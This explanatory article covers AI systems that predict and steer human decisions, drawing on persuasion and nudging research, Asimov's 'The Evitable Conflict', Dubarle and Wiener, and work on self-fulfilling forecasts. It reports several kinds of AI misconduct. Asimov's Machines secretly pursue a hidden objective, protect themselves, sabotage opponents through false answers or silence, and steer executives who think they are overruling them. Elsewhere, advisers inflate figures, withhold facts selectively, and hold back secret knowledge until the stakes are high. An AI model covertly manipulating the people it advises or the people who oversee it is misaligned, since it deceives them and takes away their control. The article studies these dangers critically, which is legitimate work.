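# AI systems that predict and steer human decisions

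## What it means to predict and steer a decision

An AI system steers a person when it selects its output (a recommendation, a page of search results, a chat reply, a reward) because of the decision that output is likely to produce. Navigation apps, video feeds, credit-scoring tools and chatbots can all steer, some by design and some as a by-product of their training. The stakes are often small, such as which video someone watches next. They are higher when the person deciding also decides for others, as judges, officials, executives and military commanders do. Institutions that give such people an AI adviser usually let the human make the final decision, but how much protection this offers depends on how well the adviser can predict the human's reaction. The central question is how far AI can steer people who believe they are deciding for themselves.

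The *target* is the decision that the system, or whoever set it up, is steering the person toward. A person's *decision function* is the rule that links what they see and hear to what they decide. *Disobedience* is any difference between the advice and the final decision, intentional or not. Someone can disobey an adviser and still make the target decision, because the adviser may have allowed for the disobedience when choosing the advice.

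### The loop

The system first observes a person's choices and the circumstances in which the person made them. It uses these observations to fit a model that estimates the person's decision function. It then runs possible outputs through the model and picks the one whose predicted response is closest to the target. After the person decides, the system observes the result, corrects the model where its prediction was wrong, and repeats the process.

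Let x be the situation, a the system's output, t the target, and g(a, x) the decision that the model predicts. The system uses g to predict the decision and steers by searching for the a that minimizes |g(a, x) − t|, the distance between the predicted decision and the target.

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager advised by an AI system. The system estimates that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. The manager underweights high probabilities, as many people do, and treats a reported 80% as 67%. A system that has learned this habit reports 94% instead, which the manager treats as 80%. The false report corrects the manager's bias here, but someone could use the same method to get the manager to approve bad loans.

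The loop can work even when people don't follow the system's recommendations. When a driver ignores a turn, Google Maps works out a new route from the car's new position. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses this example in *‘Hypernudge’* (2017) to show how data-driven guidance differs from a speed hump, which slows ambulances along with everyone else. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) first models how a person would decide unaided, then adds the shift that the AI's recommendation causes. If the person distrusts the AI, the recommendation can make them less likely to choose the recommended option. A system could exploit a consistent shift of this kind by recommending the option it is meant to prevent. Steering is harder when a person's responses follow no pattern the system can find, or when the person notices what is going on and changes how they respond.

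Much of the research uses language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, they can hold a conversation and give advice. Their training text contains a great deal of human persuasion, good and bad, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model may reproduce manipulative strategies from that text without being told to.

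In reinforcement learning, a program tries an output, receives a score for the result, and shifts toward outputs that scored well. If the score depends on what people do next, such as clicking, buying, agreeing or coming back, the training itself runs a version of the predict-and-steer loop. This doesn't require anyone to write a model of a person into the program or choose a goal other than a higher score.

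### Predicting, changing, and hitting a target

Predicting a choice, changing a choice, and changing it toward a chosen target are different abilities, and a system may have one without the others.

A field experiment on student aid shows the difference between predicting a decision and changing it. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the behavioural-design group ideas42 sent students text and email reminders to renew their applications for federal financial aid. They chose at random which students got the reminders and which formed a control group that got only the college's usual emails, so the groups should have been alike on average in everything else. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports that in 2017, 37% of the control group filed by the priority deadline, compared with 43% of the students who got reminders. The difference between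 those percentages is about 6 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 17%. The relative figure sounds more impressive, so it helps to check which one a study gives.

An accurate forecast of who will file is, by itself, a poor guide to who will respond to a reminder. Athey and colleagues found that if the college could remind only half its students, choosing those least likely to file would work very poorly. The best candidates were students with a middling chance of filing, and reminding a well-chosen half delivered about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Students in the middle can gain the most even if a reminder doubles every student's odds of filing. A 50% chance would rise to 67%, but a 5% chance would rise only to about 9.5%, and a 95% chance only to about 97%.

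Predictions of people's outcomes can still help in choosing whom to target with an intervention. Estimates of how much each person responds tend to be noisy, and *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes conditions under which plain outcome predictions pick better candidates than those estimates do.

Predictions often change people's decisions even when nobody is steering them toward a particular outcome. For example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Belief in the AI may be enough to change a choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an influence on behaviour that needs no recommendation, coercion or change of incentive. Advice does not always change decisions much. Xu and Dean cite two studies in which risk-assessment tools had little overall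 effect on judges' final decisions.

A system can also steer a decision without a good model of the person, since a fluent argument may persuade many people without being tailored to any of them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 model could talk people into a policy it had been assigned to promote, though it failed a stricter test that required finding out what its listener knew and wanted.

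When the system that makes the predictions also controls what people see, its hit rate reflects both how well it has learned what people do and how much it has steered them toward what it predicted. For example, a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, and the visitor watches it partly because it was prominent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering as ways to forecast accurately in such settings.

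### Informing, persuading, nudging and manipulating

For example, an office worker has been sitting since nine, and a program on their watch is meant to get them to stand up.

A program designed to get an office worker to stand up informs the worker if it displays the time since they last stood. It persuades if it argues the case, for example by explaining what long sitting does to the back and suggesting a walk before the next meeting. It nudges if it makes the motorised desk rise at eleven unless the worker presses a button. Yeung quotes Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's standard definition of a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". The program manipulates if it flashes a false heart-rate warning or plays on the worker's fear that colleagues think them lazy. It coerces if it locks the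 computer until the worker stands, because that removes the option to keep working while seated.

The distinctions are less clear than in the example. Researchers often use "persuasion" for any communication that changes what someone believes or does, whether or not the methods are fair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) follows that usage and then divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which gives the person evidence to weigh, and manipulation, which bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason. Philosophers disagree about exactly what separates the two.

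An adviser's purpose also matters, and its message doesn't always reveal it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes an agent that prompts a worker to stand because their vital signs suggest a health risk, and another that sends the same prompt mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules. A *hidden objective* is an aim that an adviser was given or learned, and that the person it advises doesn't know about. The second agent has one if the worker doesn't know about the insurer.

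### The channels of influence

A system can influence a decision through what it shows a person. Augmented-reality glasses, which mix computer-generated objects into the wearer's view, are an extreme example. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, imagines a sports fan who sees a passer-by in the team's jersey, advertising a bar a few blocks ahead, while others on the street see something else.

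The order and wording of information can influence a decision even when the facts stay the same. A searcher is free to read every result but, as Yeung notes, will probably visit only those on the first page or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions some evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Some influence of this kind is unavoidable, since even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one first, but an unplanned order differs from one chosen for its effect. An adviser can also influence a decision through timing, by giving its recommendation at the outset or only after the person has committed to an answer.

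An AI system can steer a decision by giving reasons without a recommendation. In one form of AI help that Li and colleagues study, the system highlights the features of a case that most affect its own judgement but doesn't show that judgement. The person still makes the decision, but looks at the highlighted features first.

Rewards such as money, discounts, points and praise are a less subtle way to steer a decision. A system that controls when rewards arrive can reward one option early and often, so that a person comes to prefer it through experience, perhaps without ever hearing an argument for it. Large economic rewards fall outside the usual definition of a nudge.

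The last channel is omission, which may be the hardest to notice. In a persuasion game built by Moore and colleagues, a listener chooses among three policy proposals, each with three effects, but doesn't know four of the nine effects. The listener initially prefers proposal C. Learning two particular missing facts would make A the best choice by the listener's own values, but learning all four would make B the best. A persuader who wants A therefore reveals only those two. Everything the persuader says can be true, and the listener can reason correctly, but still choose a proposal they would have rejected with full information.

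### What people would have done anyway

An office worker who stands up after a prompt may have been about to get coffee anyway. Influence is hard to measure because we can't observe both what a person does with the prompt and what the same person would have done without it. Statisticians write these two possible outcomes as Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A randomised experiment compares groups instead, which gives an average effect. It can show that an adviser moved decisions by 6 points across thousands of people without identifying which of them it moved. Researchers could randomise the advice given to a judge who hears hundreds of similar cases, but they would have no control group for a commander's single decision to attack.

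Studies of AI advisers often look at the adviser's *lean*, the option it favours when more than one is defensible. The *follow rate* is the share of decisions that match the lean. Alone, it is weak evidence of influence, because an adviser that leans toward the popular option will match most decisions even if everybody ignores it. If a coin toss sets the lean between two options, people who ignore the adviser will match it half the time, whatever their tastes. A follow rate of 65% is 15 percentage points above that baseline, which means that people choose a given option 30 points more often when the adviser leans toward it than when it leans the other way.

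Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read one-sided information cards. Their comparison therefore measures what conversation with an AI adds to slanted reading, which is a harder test than comparing the conversation with nothing.

### Kinds of evidence

Making an experiment more realistic means giving up some control. Moore and colleagues did this in steps, running their game with a perfectly rational bot as the listener, then with people playing assigned roles, then with people acting on their own opinions. Tests without human participants cost less, and researchers can use them to count how often a model tries manipulative tactics. But Akbulut and colleagues found that this count did not consistently predict whether the tactics worked, and Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found no correlation between detected tactics and how much people's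 beliefs changed.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | What might a machine that allows for disobedience be like? | Whether anyone could build it |
| Philosophical argument | Is such prediction coherent, given that people can react to it? | How real people behave |
| Mathematical models and simulations | If people decide by a given rule, how much control can an adviser gain? | Whether people follow that rule |
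| Laboratory tests of simple choices | Can a system learn and shift human choices under tight control? | Whether this carries over to choices people care about |
| Conversation experiments with the public | How far does talking with an AI move people, compared with a control group? | Whether trained people with real responsibility would move as far |
| Experiments with experts and officials | Do knowledge and experience protect a decision-maker? | The effect of real stakes, colleagues and procedures |
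| Records of systems in use | What happens outside the laboratory? | Usually, what people would have done without the system |
| Ethical and legal arguments | Which kinds of steering are wrong or unlawful, and why? | How common or effective they are |
| Risk scenarios | By what steps could steering end in catastrophe? | How likely each step is |

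## Fictional machines that allow for disobedience

A machine that expects people to disobey it, and allows for this in its advice, appeared in fiction decades before researchers tested anything similar. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950), an official worries about small errors in the world economy. He visits four colleagues and then consults a psychologist of robots, whose explanation alarms him more than the errors did.

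### The four Machines and their errors

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052, the world has four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern), and in each a giant computer called the Machine works out how the economy should run. Executives feed it data and receive directions, such as how much steel to make or where to put a factory. Nobody has to follow the directions, but people do because following them has ended war, famine and unemployment. They also trust the Machines, which count as robots and so obey the First Law of Robotics. This rule, which runs through Asimov's robot stories, forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm.

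Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors in the economy. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden have fallen short, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid people off. These errors do little harm, since the world would use up the extra steel in a few days, but the Machines shouldn't make any. In the Eastern Region, waste was about a thousandth of one percent of turnover in the Machine's first years and is now approaching a tenth of one percent. The official in charge there isn't worried, because the region's yeast industry has grown twenty-fold and he expects more mistakes in a more complicated business.

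Byerley can't have the Machines inspected. Mathematicians built a computer to help design a more complicated one, used that one to design the next, and went through ten such steps, so no human can now check the result. He tries asking a Machine directly. His staff feed it the original steel data, its answer and what happened, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

False data seems an unlikely cause too. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, explains that the Machine rejects any figure, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa, that clashes with its other data. To fool it, someone would have to invent a consistent set of false figures.

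That leaves the people who receive the answers, and Byerley suspects those in the Society for Humanity, a mostly Northern group of industrialists and other powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer. He finds members close to nearly every problem: five directors of World Steel, the canal engineer Francisco Villafranca, and at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar, which owns the Almaden mines. Byerley concludes that they are ignoring correct advice to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and remove its members from every responsible post.

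### Why disobeying makes no difference

Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, tells him that the plan will fail because nobody can disobey the Machine in the way he imagines. She describes a mechanism with four steps:

1. An executive departs from the Machine's directions, and the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem.
2. From such departures the Machine estimates how far this executive tends to stray, and in which direction.
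3. It shifts its next answer by just enough to cancel the expected departure.
4. The executive strays as usual and arrives at the result that the Machine wanted.

Suppose an executive always orders 10% less than the Machine advises, and the Machine's target is an order of 100 units. The Machine first advises 100 and records an order for 90. Next time it divides 100 by 0.9 and advises 111. The executive takes off the usual 10% and orders 100, believing he has overruled the Machine. In the notation of the loop described earlier, his decision function is g(a) = 0.9a, the target t is 100, and the Machine has solved g(a) = t for a.

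The Machine needs to see how an executive responds to at least two different amounts to learn his rule. An order for 90 after advice of 100 could come from a man who cuts 10 percent or from one who always takes off 10 units. To get an order for 100, the Machine should give both nearly the same advice, 111 to the first man and 110 to the second. But if the next job needs 500 units, it should advise 556 to the first and 510 to the second.

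The Machine can correct for disobedience without knowing the reason for it. The correction is the same whether an executive cuts orders out of thrift, out of spite or because they belong to the Society. Mackenzie describes cotton buyers who grade a bale by its feel, crackle and even taste, and who can't explain how they do it. He takes this as proof that the Machine still needs people, and he may be right. But a Machine with good records could still correct for a buyer who regularly graded cotton one class too high, without understanding the buyer's method. The loan system in Xu and Dean's example makes the same kind of correction when it reports 94% so that the manager will act on 80%.

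Calvin has no proof that any of this is happening. When Byerley objects that she is guessing, she agrees and says her guess rests on a lifetime's experience with robots.

### Small harms to opponents

If the Machines correct for disobedience, there should be no errors left to explain, and World Steel's rebellious directors should have ended up making the right amount of steel. Calvin answers that the Machines have a different goal from the one Byerley has in mind.

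She starts from the First Law. The Machines serve all of humanity, so for them the law must mean that they may not harm humanity, or allow it to come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity badly, and the most likely cause of serious disruption would be the destruction of the Machines. They therefore protect themselves first, for humanity's sake, and this includes weakening the few people who threaten them. They make the errors deliberately, just large enough that the Society's members lose their influence.

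The details fit Calvin's explanation fairly well. Villafranca lost his post after a cave-in at the canal, which killed nobody. His superiors ran his data through the Machine again and got a different answer from the one he had used. He insisted that he had faithfully followed the Machine's first answer. If Calvin is right, he may have been telling the truth. Another member, Rama Vrasayana, ran an iodine plant. The Machine allowed a more efficient rival to open in the same city and never warned him to modernise or merge. His plant failed, and he now works for the rival with less pay and responsibility. Consolidated Cinnabar is selling its mines to local Spaniards, who are more likely to follow the Machine's advice.

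So the Machines can get the outcome they want by giving a false answer or by keeping quiet. They don't need people to disobey them either, since Villafranca got into trouble by doing as he was told. He thought he and the Machine were both trying to finish a canal, but the Machine was trying to remove him from his job. This is a hidden objective, as defined earlier, and the Machines derived it themselves from a rule that people had given them to protect humans.

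The evidence in the story doesn't settle whether Calvin or Byerley is right. Both theories predict that Society members will turn up wherever something goes wrong. A saved copy of the Machine's first answer to Villafranca would have helped. If it matched the second answer, Villafranca had made a mistake or lied, and if it didn't, the Machine had misled him. But Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, can't find his own papers on the case. Calvin's theory is also very hard to refute, since she can use it to explain obedience and disobedience, good results and bad ones. When Deseret News (2026) retold the plot for a modern audience, it described the Machines as starting to "glitch", which is what Byerley thinks is happening before Calvin speaks.

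Byerley sees that if Calvin's theory is true, the Society is right that humanity has lost its say in its own future. "How horrible!" he says, and Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" In her view humanity never had much say. Climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood determined what happened to people, and now the Machines, which do understand those forces, are in charge and mean well. They may know that people would be happier in farming villages, or in huge cities, and may be taking them there without telling them, because people would resist if they knew.

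Calvin's comparison with the climate leaves out the Machines' ability to react to resistance. A drought doesn't change course because a farmer has dug a well, but Calvin expects Byerley to meet new obstacles at every turn if he moves against the Society. Asimov never shows what Byerley decides. If Byerley believes Calvin, he will probably drop his plan without the Machines having to act.

### A computer nobody listened to

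Asimov reversed the idea eleven years later in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). Earth has just defeated an alien enemy, and the public gives much of the credit to Multivac, a vast computer that directed the war. After the victory, three of the leaders confess to one another what they did. The chief programmer altered the data going into Multivac because he didn't trust what people were reporting. The man responsible for its results altered those too, because he knew the computer was short of spare parts and in poor condition. The head of the government didn't believe the reports he received, and made the final decisions by tossing a coin.

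Calvin's Machines need data on what they advised, what people did about it, and what happened next. Multivac is unlikely to get any of this, because the data it receives is false and it can't detect that someone rewrites its results before the leader reads them.

Rewriting the advice would not always defeat a machine of Calvin's kind. Suppose an official secretly takes 10% off every figure and the leader then takes off another 10%. If the machine has access to the final orders, it can treat the two men as one person who takes off 19%, and advise 123 units to get about 100. The coin is a more serious obstacle, because a decision made by coin toss is unrelated to the advice, and no choice of advice can bring it closer to the target. But a leader who decides this way also loses the benefit of good advice. Asimov's leaders accept that because they think the advice is worthless, which Byerley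 could hardly say about the Machines.

### Predictions that must stay secret

The Machines refuse to explain themselves. Asimov had already made secrecy a condition of prediction in his Foundation stories, which he began publishing in 1942. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon develops psychohistory, a science that forecasts the behaviour of whole populations. It works only if the population is very large, so that individual surprises average out. The population must also not know the forecast, since people who know what they are expected to do may do something else.

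Seldon takes the second condition seriously. He foresees the fall of a galactic empire and founds a colony to shorten the dark age that follows, but sends almost no psychologists there because they might work out his plan. He also leaves recordings that explain each crisis only once it has reached its peak. A second, hidden group guards the plan. When the colonists learn of this group, some come to rely on it and others set out to destroy it, and either reaction could spoil the forecasts. The group sacrifices some of its own members so that the colonists will think they have destroyed it and go back to acting as if nobody were guiding them.

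Psychohistory cannot predict what any particular person will do. The Mule, a single mutant who can control other people's emotions, disrupts the whole plan based on it. Calvin's Machines, by contrast, keep track of individual executives. One man's odd habits don't average out as they would across a large population, but a computer that has dealt with him for years may have learned them.

### Dubarle's machine for governing

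In the late 1940s, scholars discussed similar machines as a serious possibility. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which founded a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. Two months later Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and philosopher, reviewed it in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Dubarle had training in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no computers in the modern sense existed when Dubarle wrote, and none in France.

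Dubarle's article, which the activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), imagines a *machine à gouverner*, or machine for governing. It would collect information, about production and markets for example, and work out how events would probably develop, given the population's average psychology. Its forecast would also depend on the *mesures* that it was possible to take. Wiener, who translated the passage for a later book, took these to be quantities that someone could measure, which makes the machine a forecaster. But *mesures* can also mean actions, and Triclot takes Dubarle to mean the effects of policies. On that reading, the machine could compare what people would do under different policies, which is most of what it needs to steer them.

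Dubarle accepted that human behaviour is uncertain, but thought that a machine could work with probabilities. His example was the device that aimed anti-aircraft guns, with which engineers were already trying to predict what a pilot would do. It had to estimate where an aircraft would be a little later from the type of aircraft, its course so far, and the fact that the pilot knew someone was shooting at him and so had every reason to be unpredictable.

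He then compared government to the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game, and without violence it could make everyone else choose between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with its plan. Vrasayana, who loses his plant and takes a job with the competitor, is in a similar position.

Dubarle also saw a serious difficulty in predicting human affairs. The rules are incomplete and keep changing, partly because people react to the results so far. His example was the Gallup organisation's polls, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. As far as he could judge, predictions could be stable only if most players were unaware of what was going on, or if people willingly handed their decisions to a few privileged players for the sake of stability.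 In the first case, better-informed players could exploit the others and might even organise ways to keep them unaware.

Asimov uses both conditions. Seldon's colonists are unaware of his plan, and the people of 2052 are happy to leave things to the Machines, although they don't know how much they have handed over. Dubarle was horrified by the prospect and warned of a world state "worse than hell for every clear mind", in Wiener's translation. He soon became calmer. In an article of September 1950, quoted by Triclot, Dubarle wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about them.

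### Wiener's answer

Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), called the review very penetrating but disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that a person or group would use such machines to control everyone else, or that political leaders would treat people as mechanically as if a machine had designed their methods. Calvin's Machines work out an aim of their own, and Byerley thinks it no longer matters who owns the world's factories, since the owners can use them only as the Machines direct. Wiener would have asked Byerley who had set up the Machines and who was choosing the questions.

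Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's elite school for civil servants, made a similar argument in *Le Monde* in 1980, in an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted beside Dubarle's. He argued that machines for governing are not in themselves machines for influencing, since people always decide what to ask them. But he worried that if the authorities linked their computer files, they would have an idealised picture of each citizen and might encourage the citizen to live up to it.

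Wiener also objected on technical grounds that the machine could not yet account for the enormous range of things people might do. He thought it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had practically disappeared. He was judging the computers of his time, and his objection applies more strongly to Dubarle's machine, which relied on average psychology, than to Calvin's machines, which keep records on each executive.

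Wiener did think that a cruder form of the same technique was already in use. Von Neumann's game theory usually assumes that an opponent will play as well as possible. Wiener believed that Soviet strategists also took account of their opponents' psychological limits, especially how easily they tired. Calvin's Machines have the same advantage, because they plan for the executive's habit of cutting every order by 10%.

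### What the stories take for granted

In *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem searched science fiction for ideas that might help forecast the future. He praised the central theme of "The Evitable Conflict" as valuable for this purpose. But he distinguished fiction, which he called an irresponsible play of the imagination, from forecasting, whose practitioners are responsible for their statements, as scientists are. He had often finished a book and then found that someone far away had already had the same idea. Asimov and Dubarle imagined similar machines within two years of each other, which may reflect the interests of the time more than the chances of building such a machine.

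A story can show what would follow if certain assumptions were true, but not that they are true, because the author decides how the characters respond. Calvin's mechanism depends on at least four assumptions.

The Machine can only allow for disobedience that it detects. If the executive orders 90 units but records 100, the Machine will treat him as obedient and keep advising 100. The head of the European Region half suspects something like this at Almaden, where the mining company says it consulted the Machine and she has no way of checking.

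The disobedience also has to be fairly stable. Suppose the executive cuts the recommended amount by anywhere from 0% to 20%, with an average of 10%. Advice of 111 will still produce orders of about 100 on average, but any single order could be as low as 89 or as high as 111. That might be good enough for steel, which a company can store, but not for a decision that someone makes only once.

Inflating the advice works only if the executive doesn't suspect it, or at least behaves as if he doesn't. Suppose he wants to order 90 and realises that the Machine has inflated its advice to 111 because it expects him to take off 10%. He can take off 19% instead. Once the Machine has learned this, it will advise 123. He can then take off 27%, and the Machine will advise 137. Asimov avoids this contest by having the Machines keep their method secret and by giving them far more data than any executive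 has.

The last assumption is that the Machine's goal is good. Asimov guarantees this with the First Law, and Calvin relies on it whenever she reassures Byerley. Wiener saw no such guarantee. He compared a machine that learns to the genie in the bottle, which has no obligation to make decisions its owner would have made or would accept. The Machine's correction for disobedience works equally well for any goal. If the Machine's goal were for the executive to order 150 units when the public needed only 100, it would advise 167, and he would order about 150 after taking off his usual 10%.

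## Philosophical arguments about predicting people who can react

An executive who knows that the Machine has inflated its advice can correct for that, and the Machine can then adjust for his correction. Philosophers and economists have studied contests like this in the abstract, often assuming that both people and predictors reason without error. Their arguments can show when correct prediction is impossible and when a predictor that aims only at accuracy will end up steering the people it predicts, but they can't show how real people behave.

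### A person who always does the opposite

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that nobody can predict certain human choices, even if they keep the prediction secret. He imagined a "defier", a person who badly wants to prove a predictor wrong. The defier must turn left or right, knows everything the predictor knows about them, and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the defier will turn one way, the defier works this out and turns the other way. So the information implies either nothing about the choice or something false.

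Forecasters already knew that announcing a prediction can spoil it, which is why psychohistory has to stay secret in Asimov's stories. Scriven's defier works out the prediction without hearing it, so secrecy doesn't help. Expecting defiance and reversing the prediction doesn't help either, because the defier repeats the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final prediction.

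Few people are defiers in this sense. Scriven requires that surprising the predictor be worth more to the person than the difference in value between their best and worst options. A judge choosing a sentence has no such motive, but a general facing an enemy may well have one.

Someone who wants to defy a prediction but doesn't know what the predictor knows can choose at random. With n equally likely options, the predictor will be right only 1/n of the time. In Scriven's Cold War example, the Soviet Union picks one of two American cities to attack, and the United States concentrates its defences on one of them. The United States has a 50% chance of defending the right city, and the defence then has a 75% chance of working, so the overall chance of success is 37.5%. If the attacker picks from five cities, this falls to 15%. To create the extra uncertainty, the attacker must sometimes choose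 a target it values less.

Defiance can also make a person easier to steer. If someone always defies predictions, an adviser who wants them to turn right can let them believe the prediction is "left". This works every time when there are two options, but with ten it only rules one out. To avoid being steered this way, the person must know what the adviser really expects, which the adviser has good reason to hide.

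### Who finishes calculating

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in Scriven's proof, which requires that the predictor and the defier can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the defier will do, including the defier's calculation about the predictor. The defier has to work out what the predictor will conclude, so the more calculation one of them does, the more the other needs.

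Suppose that a predictor and a defier must each do at least one more step than the other to finish. If the defier can do 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but the defier would then need 1,002 to finish against that predictor. Either can beat a given opponent, but they can't both finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, because the defier runs out of time before discovering which prediction to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

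The argument still fails if the defier has unlimited time, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. Neither will ever finish unless there is some point at which both can.

Lewis and Richardson accept part of Scriven's conclusion. They agree that for any particular predictor there could be a defier who beats it, but they deny that a single defier could beat every possible predictor. The outcome then depends on each side's information and computing power, and a person facing an AI system with years of records about them would usually have less of both. The person could still defend themselves by choosing at random, which doesn't require knowing anything about the predictor. But like Asimov's coin-tossing leader, they would lose the benefit of any good advice.

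Scriven also noticed that a predictor with secret information about someone should save it for an occasion when a lot is at stake, since using it may reveal it. If an AI adviser followed this strategy, an institution that tested it on small decisions would learn little about how it would behave in a large one.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

A crowd can be easier to predict than a person determined to defy the prediction, even if the crowd hears the forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people's reactions could falsify them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for these reactions in advance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the history of the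 argument.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a share p of a town will vote, and a share R(p) then votes. If R(p) = p, the forecast is a *fixed point*, meaning it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted.

Suppose turnout is R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when the announced forecast is p. If the forecast is zero, 30% of the town votes, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 5 points to turnout. A forecast of 40% is wrong because it produces a turnout of 50%. The forecast is correct when 0.3 + 0.5p = p, which gives p = 0.6, so if the forecaster announces 60%, 60% of the town will vote.

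The method works even when people react against the forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road in proportion to the traffic they expect on it, so that when the forecast share of drivers using the road is p, the actual share is R(p) = 1 − p. If the forecast is 80%, only 20% use the road, but a forecast of 50% comes true.

If R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, it must have a fixed point. R(p) is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. The difference R(p) − p therefore can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. A continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero, so R(p) = p for some p from 0 to 1. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

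A person who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast has no fixed point, meaning no forecast p equals R(p), the resulting probability of a yes. Here R(1) = 0 and R(0) = 1. Forecasting a probability doesn't necessarily help. If the person acts whenever the forecast is below 50% and refuses otherwise, R jumps from 1 to 0 at 50% and never equals p. A crowd of people making yes-or-no choices can still have a nearly continuous R, because different people change their minds at different forecasts.

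Scriven objected that elections may contain such a jump, since supporters could react to whether the forecast shows their candidate winning or losing. Suppose 55% of voters favour a candidate, but supporters who make up 10% of the electorate will desert if the forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 45%, and any forecast below 50% produces a vote of 55%, so no forecast comes true. If the deserters made up only 3% of the electorate, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

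Jumps like this are also common outside elections. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that they often arise when decision-makers use a cut-off, for example if a bank refuses every applicant whose predicted risk is above a certain level.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can overcome the jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. Across many elections like the one in the example, the forecaster could announce 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The candidate would get 55% after the lower forecast and 45% after the higher one, so both the forecasts and the results would average 50%. This is a weaker success than Simon's because every individual forecast is still wrong by about 5 points, which anyone can see by looking at the results for each forecast separately.

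Even if a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If the town's voters respond only half as strongly as expected, so that R(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the correct forecast is 40% instead of 60%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

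### Choosing between forecasts that would both come true

Suppose that a forecast of 20% would come true if announced, and so would a forecast of 80%. An honest forecaster can announce either. A forecaster who prefers one outcome, or whose employer does, can therefore steer people toward it without saying anything false, and nobody who later compares the forecast with the result will find an error.

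Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money if they expect others to. The chance of a run after a forecast of p is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are correct if the newspaper publishes them. The 60% forecast is unstable, however. After a forecast of 70%, the chance of a run is 71.8%, and if the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the new chance, the forecast will rise toward 90%. If it starts at 50%, the same revisions will lower the forecast toward 10%.

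Accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to publish. A common measure of error squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a bank run as 1 and no run as 0. If a forecast p is a fixed point, meaning that publishing it makes the probability of a run equal to p, its average squared error is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. A forecaster choosing among these three by this measure would reject 60% but have no preference between 10% and 90%, even though publishing 90% makes a run far more likely.

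Palacio-Vera distinguishes conformists, who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from contrarians, who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid traffic. Conformists can make several different forecasts come true, which gives a forecaster room to steer them. Contrarians tend to push the outcome back toward one value. A forecaster can still influence contrarians with a false forecast, but they will be able to see that it was false.

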